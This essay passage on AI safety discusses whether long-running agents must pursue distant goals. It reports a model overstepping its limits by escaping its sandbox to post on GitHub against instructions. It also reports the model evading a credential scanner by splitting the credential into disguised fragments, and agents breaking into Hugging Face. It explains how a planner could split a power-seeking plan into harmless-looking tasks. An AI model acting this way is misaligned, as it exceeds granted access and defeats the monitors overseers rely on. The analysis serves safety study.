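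The system that assigns the tasks is the hardest to limit to short-term goals. It has to decide which pieces will be useful together, and its work is difficult to judge until they are combined. If training rewards it for the finished project, it benefits from any resources it gains before the project ends. It could also divide a plan for gaining them into harmless-looking tasks, such as opening an account, writing a script and moving some files. It would then gain power through agents that have no incentive to seek power themselves.

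Carlsmith expects projects with very long-term goals to push developers towards building agents out of trained components, with no update that depends directly on whether the agent reaches the long-term goal. For example, a company that wants a model to maximize its profit over a year can't easily train it by waiting a year after every attempt, so it may do better to build an agent this way. Such an agent wouldn't fit Carlsmith's definition of a schemer, but he thinks it could still behave like one. Showing that every component had short training wouldn't rule out that the agent as a whole pursues profit over a year.

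### The demand for long-running agents

Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. Developers now train language models to work on their own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of one such model, which had disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

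In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but it instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which asked for a submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but people had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

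On another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. After a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its program ran. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately wasn't enough, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A project made of short tasks has the same problem if reviewers check only the individual tasks.

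OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When it replayed a few of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is reassuring only about internal use of that model, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation the same month.

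OpenAI's decision to restore access is good evidence of demand for long runs, because the company had seen these failures and still thought the runs were worth having. It is weaker evidence that useful work requires aiming at distant outcomes. A disproof and a faster training method are both finished products people can check. The model needed a long time to find them, but neither task required it to aim at any outcome after delivery. The long duration also gave it time to escape from its sandbox, and a model limited to half an hour couldn't have used an escape that took an hour to find.

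OpenAI doesn't report how a series of shorter runs would have done on the same problems. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same total computing time and let each short run pass only its proofs or code to the next. It would count both solutions and attempts to leave the sandbox. If the short runs solved nearly as many problems with far fewer such attempts, much of the demand for long runs would be avoidable.

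Some work would still need someone to aim at outcomes years away, such as deciding which image formats the library should support. A maintainer can do this and give the agents only short tasks. But 40 agents that each finish a task every 15 minutes would produce 160 results an hour, leaving the maintainer less than 23 seconds to review each one and decide what should come next. The maintainer would soon have a strong reason to let another agent do the planning.
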